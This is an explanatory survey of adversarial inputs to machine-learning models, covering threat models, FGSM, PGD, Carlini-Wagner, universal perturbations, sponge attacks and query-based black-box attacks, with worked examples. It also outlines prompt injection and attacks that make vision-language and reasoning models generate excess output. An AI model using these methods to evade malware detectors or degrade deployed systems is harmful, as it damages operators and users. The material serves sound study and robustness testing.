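# Crafting adversarial inputs to mislead machine-learning models

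## What an adversarial input is and what its maker needs

An adversarial input is an image, text, sound or file that someone has made or altered so that a machine-learning model gives an output that person wants and the model's operator does not. In the usual example, AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, correctly labels a photograph of a dog. Adding a certain faint pattern to the pixels changes AlexNet's label to "ostrich", though people still see the same dog. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, reprints the example with the pattern exaggerated so that readers can see it.

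Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) produced that example in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and coined the term "adversarial examples" for such inputs. They chose their images at random, and the network classified every altered image they show as an ostrich. The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, less than two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. They also tried random noise on handwritten digits. The network still classified about half of the digits correctly when the noise was strong enough to make them hard to read, but it misclassified all of them after crafted changes many times smaller. The direction of the change therefore matters more than its size, and the attacker has to find a direction that misleads the model.

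### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier takes in a list of numbers. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017), the online version of a 2013 conference paper, Biggio, Corona and colleagues represented each 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digit as 784 brightness values, which they divided by 255 to bring them between 0 and 1. A colour photograph has three such values per pixel. Before the model receives these values, software usually decodes the image file and may also rotate or resize the picture. These steps are called preprocessing.

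The classifier uses the list, written x, to compute a score for each category it covers, and outputs the category with the highest score. A loss function L(x, y) gives a single number for how badly those scores fit a label y. The loss is low when the score for y is well above the rest and high otherwise. Engineers train a model by holding the images fixed and adjusting the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until the loss on the correct labels is low. An attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image until the loss on the correct label is high.

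An attacker who has the gradient of the loss with respect to the input knows which way to change every pixel without testing them one at a time. The gradient has one entry for each brightness value in the image, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

A toy image with three pixels is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a classifier has a single score,

g(x) = 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.9

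and outputs "dog" when the score is above zero and "ostrich" when it is below. For the image x = (0.50, 0.40, 0.70) the score is 2.0 − 2.4 + 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the output is "dog". The gradient of the score is (4, −6, 2). To lower the score, an attacker should darken the first and third pixels and brighten the second. The change the attacker adds is the perturbation, written δ, and here are two that work:

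| Perturbation δ | New score | L∞ norm | L2 norm | L0 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.01, +0.01, −0.01) | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.017 | 3 |
| (0, +0.02, 0) | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |

The last three columns measure the size of each perturbation in different ways. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance. The L0 norm is the number of values changed. Both perturbations make the model label the dog an ostrich, but which one is smaller depends on the norm. An attacker with an L∞ limit of 0.01 can make only the first, while an attacker limited to changing one pixel can make only the second. A claim that a model withstands small changes therefore means little without a specified norm.

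In this toy example, the gradient is the same everywhere because the score is just a weighted sum. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so most attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient at each step.

### The attack as a constrained search

With these pieces the attack becomes a search problem. Take an input x with correct label y, and fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make. The attacker looks for a δ such that

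‖δ‖ ≤ ε and the model's output for x + δ is not y.

That is an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong output. A targeted attack changes the second condition to require one chosen label t, such as "ostrich". In both cases x + δ must still be a valid image, with every value in its permitted range. A budget of 8/255 in the L∞ norm lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 steps.

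Szegedy and colleagues fixed the target label and searched for the smallest δ, in the L2 norm, that would produce it. That problem is too hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they used a general-purpose optimisation routine to find an approximate answer. Biggio and colleagues instead fixed the maximum size of δ and pushed the classifier's score as far to the wrong side as that limit allowed. They reasoned that a defender can stop an input that only just crosses the line by shifting the threshold slightly, so a sensible attacker aims for a confident mistake. In their digit experiment, they altered a "3" so that a simple classifier labelled it "7", with the total change limited to 5,000 grey levels across the image, or about six per pixel on average.

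The small limit on the size of the change stands in for a requirement that people not notice it. That requirement doesn't apply when nobody will inspect the input. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), the American research non-profit's regularly updated catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, cautions that whether a person can perceive the change "may not always be a concern". The input must still do what the attacker needs it to do. A spam message has to sell something, and a malicious file has to run.

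In the malware experiment by Biggio and colleagues, for example, the budget was the number of keywords the simulated attacker could add to a PDF file. The detectors judged files by counting structural keywords, which a reader of the document would not look at. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing an embedded object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, while adding one is easy. Five to ten additions were enough to get malicious files past a linear detector almost every time.

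Experiments of this kind commonly use two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the effect the attacker sought, though studies define that effect differently. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within the budget. Nobody can try every possible δ, so researchers estimate robust accuracy with the attacks they have, and a better attack can only lower the estimate. In the PDF experiment, an early example of this problem, the small neural networks seemed much harder to evade than the linear detectors because the search stalled far from the decision boundary, where the networks' gradient was close to zero. When the researchers added a term that drew the search towards the features of legitimate files, evasion became much more successful.

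### What the attacker wants, knows, can reach and may change

A result about adversarial inputs holds only for a particular kind of attacker, which a threat model describes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scheme that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March to give the field a common vocabulary. For adversarial inputs, the scheme fits under four headings: the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and permitted changes.

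The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by whether their goal is to compromise a system's integrity, availability or privacy. Most adversarial inputs attack integrity by making a working model produce a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing, which NIST calls evasion. Some attack availability, for example by making a model use far more computing time or energy than normal. An attacker's goal can also be targeted or untargeted, but older papers may use these terms differently. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, uses "targeted" for an attack on a particular user or set of samples, whatever wrong label results.

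Attackers differ in how much they know about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. Vassilev and colleagues define the term more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data and any defences, and say the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. Vassilev and colleagues consider this the most practical setting because it requires only the interface that ordinary customers use. A range of "gray-box" cases falls between the two, such as when an attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters.

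Even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker knows an image classifier takes pixels as input, and can guess that an animal classifier learned from pictures of animals. That is often enough to train a surrogate, a model the attacker owns and uses as a stand-in for the target. If an input made on the surrogate also misleads the target, researchers say it transfers.

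Access is separate from knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities an attacker might have, including control of the training data, the model and its source code. To use an adversarial input, an attacker needs control only of "testing data", meaning whatever reaches the model once it is in use. Black-box attacks usually need query access too, and it matters whether a query returns confidence scores or just a label.

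The taxonomy has no separate branch for permitted changes. It covers them through distance limits for images and application constraints, such as requiring altered text to keep its meaning and altered network traffic to remain valid. Permitted changes deserve as much of a defender's attention as the other factors, because testing a model only against changes within an L∞ limit of 8/255 doesn't show whether it can withstand an attacker who sticks a large, bright label in one corner of the image.

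The PDF experiment also had a threat model with a weaker attacker, who wanted a malicious file to pass as legitimate. The attacker knew which keywords the detector counted and what type of classifier it was, but not its parameters or training data. The attacker could see the detector's labels for 100 sample files, a fifth of the number used in training, and could add up to 50 keywords but remove none. With a surrogate trained on those 100 files, Biggio and colleagues evaded the detectors only slightly less often than with full knowledge.

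### Related attacks

An adversarial input in the strict sense exploits a model as its developers left it. Several other attacks are described in similar terms but require earlier tampering. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data or the model, and the damage shows up later on inputs that may be ordinary. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first teaches the model, usually through poisoned data, to respond to a trigger such as a small pattern, and later places that trigger in an input.

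Prompt injection is text or other content placed in a language model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. It may come directly from the user or from a web page or document that the model processes. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce material its developer trained it to refuse.

These categories overlap. An attacker could use a pixel perturbation to carry an instruction to a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. That image would be both an adversarial input and a prompt injection. MITRE lists the crafting of adversarial data under "predictive AI" and prompt injection under generative and agentic AI, so such an image doesn't fit neatly under either entry.

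### Preparing the input

Much of the attacker's work comes before the adversarial input reaches the target. MITRE groups this work under "AI Attack Staging" in the July 2026 release of ATLAS. The attacker first needs a model to work on. Some attackers have the target itself, because they have stolen a copy or because its parameters are public. The rest need a surrogate, which MITRE calls a proxy model. They can train one on data similar to the target's, use a ready-made model, or imitate the target by sending it many queries and using its answers as training labels.

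Then comes the crafting. MITRE lists five methods under the entry "Craft Adversarial Data":

- White-box optimization: the attacker has full access to the target and optimises the input directly against it. MITRE describes the results as the most effective against that target.
- Black-box optimization: the attacker sends versions of the input to the target and improves them according to the answers. This takes much less access but more queries, and generally works less well.
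- Black-box transfer: the attacker runs a white-box attack on one or more proxy models and counts on the result to carry over.
- Manual modification: the attacker changes by hand the parts of the input that the model probably relies on, and keeps trying until something works.
- Inserting a backdoor trigger: the attacker adds the pattern to which an already poisoned model responds.

The last is there because a trigger has to get into an input somehow, although the weakness it exploits dates from training.

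Next, the attacker checks that the input works, a step MITRE calls "Verify Attack". This can be done on an offline copy of the target model or with a few queries to the live system. The attacker can then save the input for later. They may check it once and use it against many devices that run copies of the same model, or test it as a file and later print it and place it in front of a camera.

All this is hard to detect because operators can monitor only activity that reaches their own systems. Optimisation on a stolen, public or home-made model sends them no traffic, and two or three test queries look like any customer's. Black-box optimisation and imitation by query are easier to notice because both need many requests through an interface that the operator may be monitoring. An attacker who downloads data or model files from the operator's servers may also appear in the access records. But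 a defender can't count on any of these signs. In the hardest case to detect, the operator receives nothing before the finished input, so the defence has to work on that input.

### From spam filters to neural networks

The first attacks of this kind in the research literature were on spam filters. By 2004 spammers were slipping innocent words into their messages and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated this as a game between filter and spammer. They computed a "minimum cost camouflage", the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message through, against naive Bayes, a common type of filter that in effect adds up a weight for each word. The spammer goes ahead only if the changes cost less than the delivered message is worth. Szegedy and colleagues later ran the same kind of search on images, with pixel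 distance in place of the spammer's costs. Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that the spammer knew every number inside the filter.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic. Their attacker could only query the filter by sending messages to a test account and seeing whether they were blocked. They trained filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages and attacked them in simulation. An attacker with a list of 1,000 common English words needed a median of 34 word changes and about 25,000 queries to get a message past a naive Bayes filter. For a maximum entropy filter, the medians were 12 changes and about 10,000 queries. These medians somewhat understate the difficulty of the attack because they exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the filter's decision. Those made up 16% of all runs for naive Bayes and 28% for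 maximum entropy.

The same year, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied padding spam with words typical of legitimate mail. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), they found that random or merely common words didn't work against naive Bayes. A spammer needed some knowledge of the filter to pick effective words.

Much of the later literature dates the field from the work on deep networks, but Biggio and Roli object, citing mainly the spam papers. The method changed in 2013, when Biggio's group and Szegedy's independently began to use gradients to find adversarial inputs. Biggio's group attacked support vector machines (a standard type of classifier) and small neural networks, while Szegedy's attacked the deep networks that had recently become good at recognising images. The work on deep networks got the attention, partly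 because the changes to the images were invisible. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) highlighted two more of Szegedy and colleagues' findings. Simple linear models had the same weakness, so depth alone could not be the cause. Also, an image made to fool one network often fooled others with a different architecture or different training data, so an attacker might not need the target model.

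## Experiments with full access to the model

If simple linear models have the same weakness as deep networks, an attack designed for a linear model might also work on a deep one. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy tested that idea in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their white-box attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), needs only one gradient computation per image, whereas the search that Szegedy's group used in 2013 needed a long optimisation.

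### One step along the gradient

FGSM alters an image x with correct label y like this:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and the sign function replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1. Every brightness value therefore moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss on the correct label. Ignoring the size of the entries makes sense under an L∞ limit, because moving a value that barely affects the loss doesn't reduce how far the others can move. In the three-pixel example, FGSM with ε = 0.01 produces the first perturbation in the table, (−0.01, +0.01, −0.01). A targeted attack instead moves each value in the direction that lowers the loss on the target label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes this as a single step of gradient descent.

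Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to make the best-known adversarial image. They added an FGSM perturbation to a photograph of a panda, with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, then labelled the panda a gibbon. According to Papernotes' *Adversarial Examples*, a page of notes on their paper, the network had 57.7% confidence in "panda" before the change and 99.3% confidence in "gibbon" after it.

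### Why many tiny changes add up

A larger linear example shows how such a faint pattern can have a large effect. Suppose a classifier takes a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which is 3,072 brightness values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and labels the image "dog" if the total is positive. One image scores +0.5, and the attacker can change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.0314.

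Changing a single value by the full budget moves the score by 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.0003, which is nothing next to 0.5. But the sign attack moves every value in the direction that lowers the score, so all 3,072 contributions add up:

3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.96

The score falls from +0.5 to −0.46 and the dog label is gone.

Now suppose someone changes every value by the same amount but picks each direction with a coin toss. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. What remains is typically the square root of 3,072, or about 55, contributions:

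55 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.017

The score stays close to 0.5. Both perturbations have the same L∞ and L2 norms and differ only in direction. A person would probably see both as faint grain.

Goodfellow and colleagues generalised this to n inputs with weights of average size m. The sign attack moves the score by ε·m·n, so its effect grows with the number of inputs while the largest change to any one input stays at ε. When the weights are all the same size, random signs move the score by only about ε·m·√n. The sign attack is then about √n times as effective, which is 1.7 times with three inputs, 55 times with 3,072, and 388 times with the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel colour image.

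FGSM is the best possible L∞ attack on a linear model. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. It also worked on deep networks, which aren't linear, though researchers still disagree about how much of their vulnerability the linear case explains. On MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, a small deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered test images at the same ε, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories, another network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1.

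These are 2014 results on small networks, and the budgets were large. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, though people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 budget applied to images that the researchers had already rescaled, so it isn't comparable with 8/255. In a control experiment, a network trained on digits with random changes of ±ε still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, which supports the contrast with random noise.

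### Many small steps

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then moves the whole distance ε, even though the best direction may change along the way. Figures in a 2018 survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, are consistent with this problem. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the error rates FGSM produced stayed between about 63% and 69% as the budget ε increased sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 brightness steps.

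The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues did this in 2016. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the method closely under the name projected gradient descent (PGD) and argued for it as the standard test of a model. It works like this:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
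2. Compute the gradient at that point and move every value by a small step α according to the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget, by returning any value that has moved too far to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. Then restart from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, each step is

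xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)))

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 brightness levels and, during training, seven steps of 2 levels each. If, for simplicity, the search starts at a pixel's original brightness of 100, four upward steps bring the pixel to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection puts it back at 108. If the gradient then changes sign because other pixels have changed, the next step lowers the pixel to 106. FGSM cannot make this correction because it takes only one step.

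PGD maximises the same loss as FGSM under the same limit on perturbation size, but needs more computation. A run of 100 steps with 20 restarts takes 2,000 gradient computations per image, and might still miss the worst perturbation because the loss has many separate peaks. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended far apart, but at very similar loss values. The researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, though they allowed that rare, much higher peaks might exist.

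The number of attack steps affects the measured accuracy. On a CIFAR-10 network hardened by adversarial training, accuracy was 56.1% under single-step FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Testing it only with FGSM would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026), a teaching study, compared FGSM and PGD on a small, undefended MNIST classifier. PGD took 20 steps of size 0.01.

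| Budget ε (L∞) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 98.6% | 95.0% | 84.6% | 60.2% | 27.9% | 1.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 98.6% | 93.9% | 75.1% | 32.5% | 6.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between the two methods is widest at middling budgets. Neither achieves much with a very small budget, and at 0.30 a single step is enough for almost every digit. Mądry and colleagues found much the same at 0.30 in 2017, when FGSM cut an undefended network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. They also pointed out that an attacker with a budget above 0.5 could turn any image uniformly grey, so the test would no longer measure anything about the classifier. Chance had little effect on the 2026 figures, as five different random starts at ε = 0.15 gave accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%.

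MNIST is an easy dataset, and the network was tiny. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports results for a much larger image classifier, a WideResNet-28-10 with ordinary training. It classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its robust accuracy at 8/255 was 0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The number of inputs and the budget are the same as in the linear example.

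### The smallest change that works

PGD requires a budget ε chosen in advance, and the attack then uses as much of it as it can. The result shows whether the model fails within ε, but not how small a change would have been enough to make it fail. In the linear example, the sign attack moved every value by 8 brightness steps, when just over 4 would have brought the score to zero.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had already turned the problem round. They fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce it, as Szegedy's group had done, but with a better objective. For a target label t, the attack minimises

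‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

while keeping x + δ a valid image. The first term is the distance from the original. The second is a penalty for not yet having reached the target:

f(x′) = max(highest score of any other label − score of t, 0)

Suppose a network gives "dog" a score of 4.0 and the target "ostrich" 1.5. The penalty is the difference, 2.5, and the search lowers it by raising the ostrich score or reducing the dog score. Once the scores are equal, the penalty is zero and the search only has to reduce the distance. An attacker who wants the network to misclassify the input with high confidence can keep the penalty above zero until the ostrich score exceeds the dog score by a chosen margin.

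This formula uses the network's raw scores, before the last layer turns them into probabilities. The usual loss uses the probabilities. When a network is extremely confident, that loss can be so flat that the computer rounds its gradient to zero, and the search stops. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure of some earlier attacks on defensive distillation to this rounding. They tried seven penalties and found that the choice could change the size of the resulting perturbation by a factor of three.

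The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the search stays close to the original image and never reaches the target, and if it is too large, the search reaches the target but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore looked for the smallest c that worked. In their comparison of penalties, they tried 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per attack, though most searches came close to their final answer within 1,000 steps. They estimated that the finished attack took at most a few minutes per image.

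They also rounded every pixel to a whole brightness level before counting an attack as successful. Earlier work had mostly ignored rounding, which did little harm when perturbations were large, but theirs were small enough for rounding to undo some of them.

The attack has versions for the L0, L2 and L∞ norms. All three produced the chosen label for every image tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ImageNet comparison used 1,000 photographs that Inception v3, a Google network, had classified correctly. Perturbations could be any size. The table gives success rates for the L∞ versions, with the average size of the successful perturbations in brackets.

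| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
| Iterative FGSM | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

Adjacent brightness levels differ by about 0.004, so every method needed only a tiny change to produce some wrong label. The methods differed when the attacker wanted a particular label. A single step of FGSM almost never produced it, whatever the step size, while many small steps almost always did. Carlini and Wagner's attack improved on iterative FGSM mainly by making smaller perturbations. Digits needed larger changes than photographs, with a random target requiring an average L∞ change of 0.16 on MNIST and 0.013 on CIFAR-10.

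These are 2016 figures for undefended networks. The method has less of an advantage when the budget is fixed in advance. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with Carlini and Wagner's objective on their hardened CIFAR-10 network and measured 46.8% accuracy, against 45.8% with the ordinary loss. Salvatore and colleagues also fixed the budget in their 2026 measurement, for which they used AutoAttack. Carlini and Wagner's approach is more useful for measuring how much an image must change before the network misclassifies it.

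### One perturbation for many images

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. An attacker trying to disrupt a live camera may not have the image in advance, or the time to run an optimisation on it. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues looked for a single δ that would change the label of most images.

Their algorithm starts with δ = 0 and works through a collection of sample images. If the current δ already changes an image's label, the algorithm moves on to the next image. If not, it computes the smallest extra change that would push the image across the nearest decision boundary, adds it to δ, and shrinks δ back into the budget if necessary. It goes through the collection several times, until δ changes the labels of a chosen share of the images. The algorithm needs to compute δ only once, and attacking an image then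 takes one addition per brightness value.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" computed one perturbation for each of six networks of the time, using 10,000 ImageNet training images and an L∞ budget of 10 brightness steps, and tested it on 50,000 other images. The perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of the images, depending on the network. The share was 78.9% for GoogLeNet and 84.0% for ResNet-152, the deepest of the six. This "fooling ratio" counts any change of label, including from one wrong label to another, so it isn't quite the same as an error rate.

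From only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the thousand categories, the algorithm produced a δ that changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of the test images. Processing the images in a different order gave a different δ that also worked, so a defender can't just block one known pattern. Most of the new labels came from a few "dominant" categories, which the researchers suspected take up large regions of the space of possible images. The researchers did not choose these categories, because the algorithm is untargeted. An attacker who needs a particular label would have to change the algorithm.

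*VidDoS* (2026) extends the idea to language models that take video, with an attack meant to slow the model down rather than make its output wrong. The paper gives two reasons why video calls for a universal perturbation. These models combine information across frames, which tends to filter out a change made for one frame as noise, and a real-time system leaves no time to optimise a perturbation for each input.

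### Inputs that raise the cost of computing

An input can harm a model's operator even when the model answers correctly, if it makes the answer take far more time or electricity than normal. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) named such inputs for the energy they soak up. Vassilev and colleagues call these "energy-latency" attacks and list them only for predictive AI.

The attack relies on the fact that two inputs of the same size can require different amounts of computation. In language models, much of the difference comes from tokens, the pieces into which software splits text before the model processes it. A common word may be one token, while an unfamiliar string may need one token per character. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, the 16-character word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes 4 tokens. With a single typing error it becomes 7 tokens, and a 16-character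 string of alternating letters and slashes becomes 16. A translation model also runs once for every token it produces, so an input that leads to a long output requires even more computation.

In image models, many of the intermediate values are zero, and some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. A sponge image makes as many of those values as possible large, so the chip skips fewer multiplications and uses more energy. An attacker with full access to the model can search for such an image as in the other attacks, but follows the gradient of the total internal activity instead of the gradient of the loss.

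Text can't be changed in the small steps that gradient methods need, so the researchers used a genetic algorithm for language models. It started with 1,000 random strings and used the operations inside the model to estimate how much computation each required. It then kept the tenth that required the most, combined and altered them to make the next generation, and repeated this 1,000 times. Finding a good sponge this way takes about a million evaluations, but the attacker can then reuse it.

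On an English-to-German translation model, with inputs of length 15, a graphics processor used 8.6 joules for natural text and 239 joules for the sponge input, a 28-fold increase. Processing time rose 24-fold. A later translation model showed a 31-fold increase in energy. On a test of grammatical judgement, the increase was only 11% at the same length, because the model gives a short, fixed kind of answer. Random strings also took more energy than natural text, 13.5 times as much in one task, so part of the effect requires no knowledge of the model. The effect was much weaker on image models.

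These measurements date from 2020. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (July 2026), Raptis and Stratigopoulos tested spiking neural networks, whose units send pulses only when something changes. These networks use little energy on chips built for them when they send few pulses, which makes them attractive for battery-powered sensors. With full access to three such networks, the researchers optimised a separate sponge (a change designed to raise energy use) for each input and raised the number of operations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6. The predicted category stayed the same for at least 98% of inputs, so someone monitoring only accuracy would not notice the attack. The researchers calculated the energy from the number of operations and did not measure it on a chip.

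Raptis and Stratigopoulos also built a universal sponge, a fixed pattern of changes that took about a minute to compute and worked on every later input. It raised the number of operations by only 9% to 24%, but they still consider it the more realistic threat because optimising a sponge for each input may take too long for a live sensor. A conventional image network is a poor target for a universal sponge because it does almost the same arithmetic for every image. They note that an earlier group tried one on the main computation of an object detector and failed. That group then succeeded by flooding the detector's final sorting stage with overlapping boxes.

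Attacks on vision-language models can combine the two mechanisms by perturbing an image so that the model generates more text. *ChronoPatch* (2026) notes that the amount of computation grows roughly in line with the number of tokens generated. The model stops when it produces a special end-of-text token, so an attacker with access to the gradients can look for a perturbation that makes this token less likely. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025) describes earlier attacks that do this while also making the model's next-word predictions less certain and its internal states more varied. It identifies a weakness in these attacks, which is that they optimise over a single pass through the model. Because the model feeds each word it generates back in as input, a perturbation that delays the ending in that one pass may not keep delaying it over a long answer.

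When an attack makes a model write until it reaches its output limit, the reported increase depends largely on the limit the operator chose, according to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026). If a normal answer takes 100 tokens, the same attack is reported as a 10-fold increase with a limit of 1,000 and a 100-fold increase with a limit of 10,000. The reported increase also depends on what the output is compared with. The survey gives the example of *ReasoningBomb*, an attack on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Its reported ratio of 286.7 compares the length of the model's output with that of the attacker's prompt. Compared with ordinary queries, the attack produced six to seven times as many tokens, an average of 18,759. *OverThink*, also in the survey, increased the amount of reasoning by up to 46 times while the answers stayed correct. The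 attacker does this by placing decoy problems in public content that the model will read, without perturbing any pixels.

### How far full access settles the matter

Carlini and Wagner describe two ways to find out how robust a model is. One is to prove that no perturbation within the budget works, which gives a lower bound but is hard to do for real networks. The other is to attack the model, and every success lowers the upper bound. White-box experiments are the most severe form of the second approach, since the tester has everything an attacker could have. Salvatore and colleagues note that robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound.

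A low accuracy under attack is therefore much more certain than a high one. The WideResNet's 0% is final for that network, test set and budget, because the attack found a perturbation of each counted image that makes the network misclassify it. Mądry and colleagues' hardened MNIST network kept at least 89.3% accuracy in their tests, with the lowest figure coming from an attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts, but a better attack would lower that figure. Both results cover only the changes that the testers allowed.

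A white-box success does not show that a real attacker could repeat it. The same researchers attacked their hardened CIFAR-10 network using the same budget and seven steps of PGD each time. Accuracy fell from 87.3% without an attack to 50.0% when they used the network's own gradients, 64.2% when they made the images on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they made them on a version with ordinary training. For that network, almost all of the damage depended on having the right parameters or something close to them.

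Carlini and Wagner called full access "a conservative and realistic assumption", because an attacker who can only query a model can train a surrogate and attack that instead. The danger to the original model then depends on how much the attacker can learn from its answers and how well perturbations transfer to it from the surrogate.

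## Experiments with only queries or a stand-in model

An attacker who lacks the target model's parameters can either send it many versions of an image and use the outputs to adjust the image, or make the adversarial image on a stand-in model and rely on it to fool the target too. The target's operator can count, limit and charge for queries. The second method, called a transfer attack, may need no queries, but it fails more often.

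### Estimating the gradient from scores

Some services return a confidence score for each label. An attacker can turn those scores into the loss L for any image they send, and two such values reveal how the loss changes along one line. The attacker picks a random direction u, which is a list of numbers as long as the image. They move the image a small distance h along u, then the same distance the opposite way, and compute

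[L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)] / (2h) · u

The fraction is the slope of the loss along u. Multiplying it by u gives a rough estimate of the gradient, and averaging the estimates from many random directions gives a better one.

The earlier three-pixel classifier, whose score has the gradient (4, −6, 2), shows why averaging works. Suppose an attacker who knows none of these numbers measures the slope of the score along four directions:

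| Direction u | Slope along u | Slope × u |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, −1) | −4 | (−4, −4, 4) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 12 | (12, −12, 12) |
| (1, −1, −1) | 8 | (8, −8, −8) |

Every guess is wrong, but after eight queries their average is (4, −6, 2). This equals the gradient because the score is linear and the four directions balance each other. With random directions and a real network, the average only approaches the gradient.

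Some earlier attacks estimated the gradient by changing one brightness value at a time, which takes two queries per value, or about 300,000 for a 224-by-224-pixel colour image. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues instead estimated the gradient by changing the image in random directions, then used the sign of the estimate in projected gradient descent. They gave each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs a random target label and allowed each brightness value to change by up to 0.05, or about 13 brightness levels. The attack produced the target label for 99.2% of the photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries.

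### Random search

An attacker who sees scores can also do without any gradient. The attack that Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) describe in *Square Attack* is little more than trial and error:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each colour by the full budget ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε, with one random sign for each colour.
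3. Send the result to the target. Keep the change if it has reduced the correct label's lead over the next label, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes.

Each attempt uses one query. Squares work well because many image networks process a picture in small square patches, and a square covers more whole patches than any other shape with the same number of pixels. On ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average, compared with 401 for a version that scattered the changed pixels and gave each its own random sign.

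With a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the untargeted attack failed on at most 0.3% of ImageNet photographs for each of three networks. It used an average of 31 to 197 queries, depending on the network. On VGG-16, an older network, the median was 1, so the opening stripes alone were enough for at least half the photographs.

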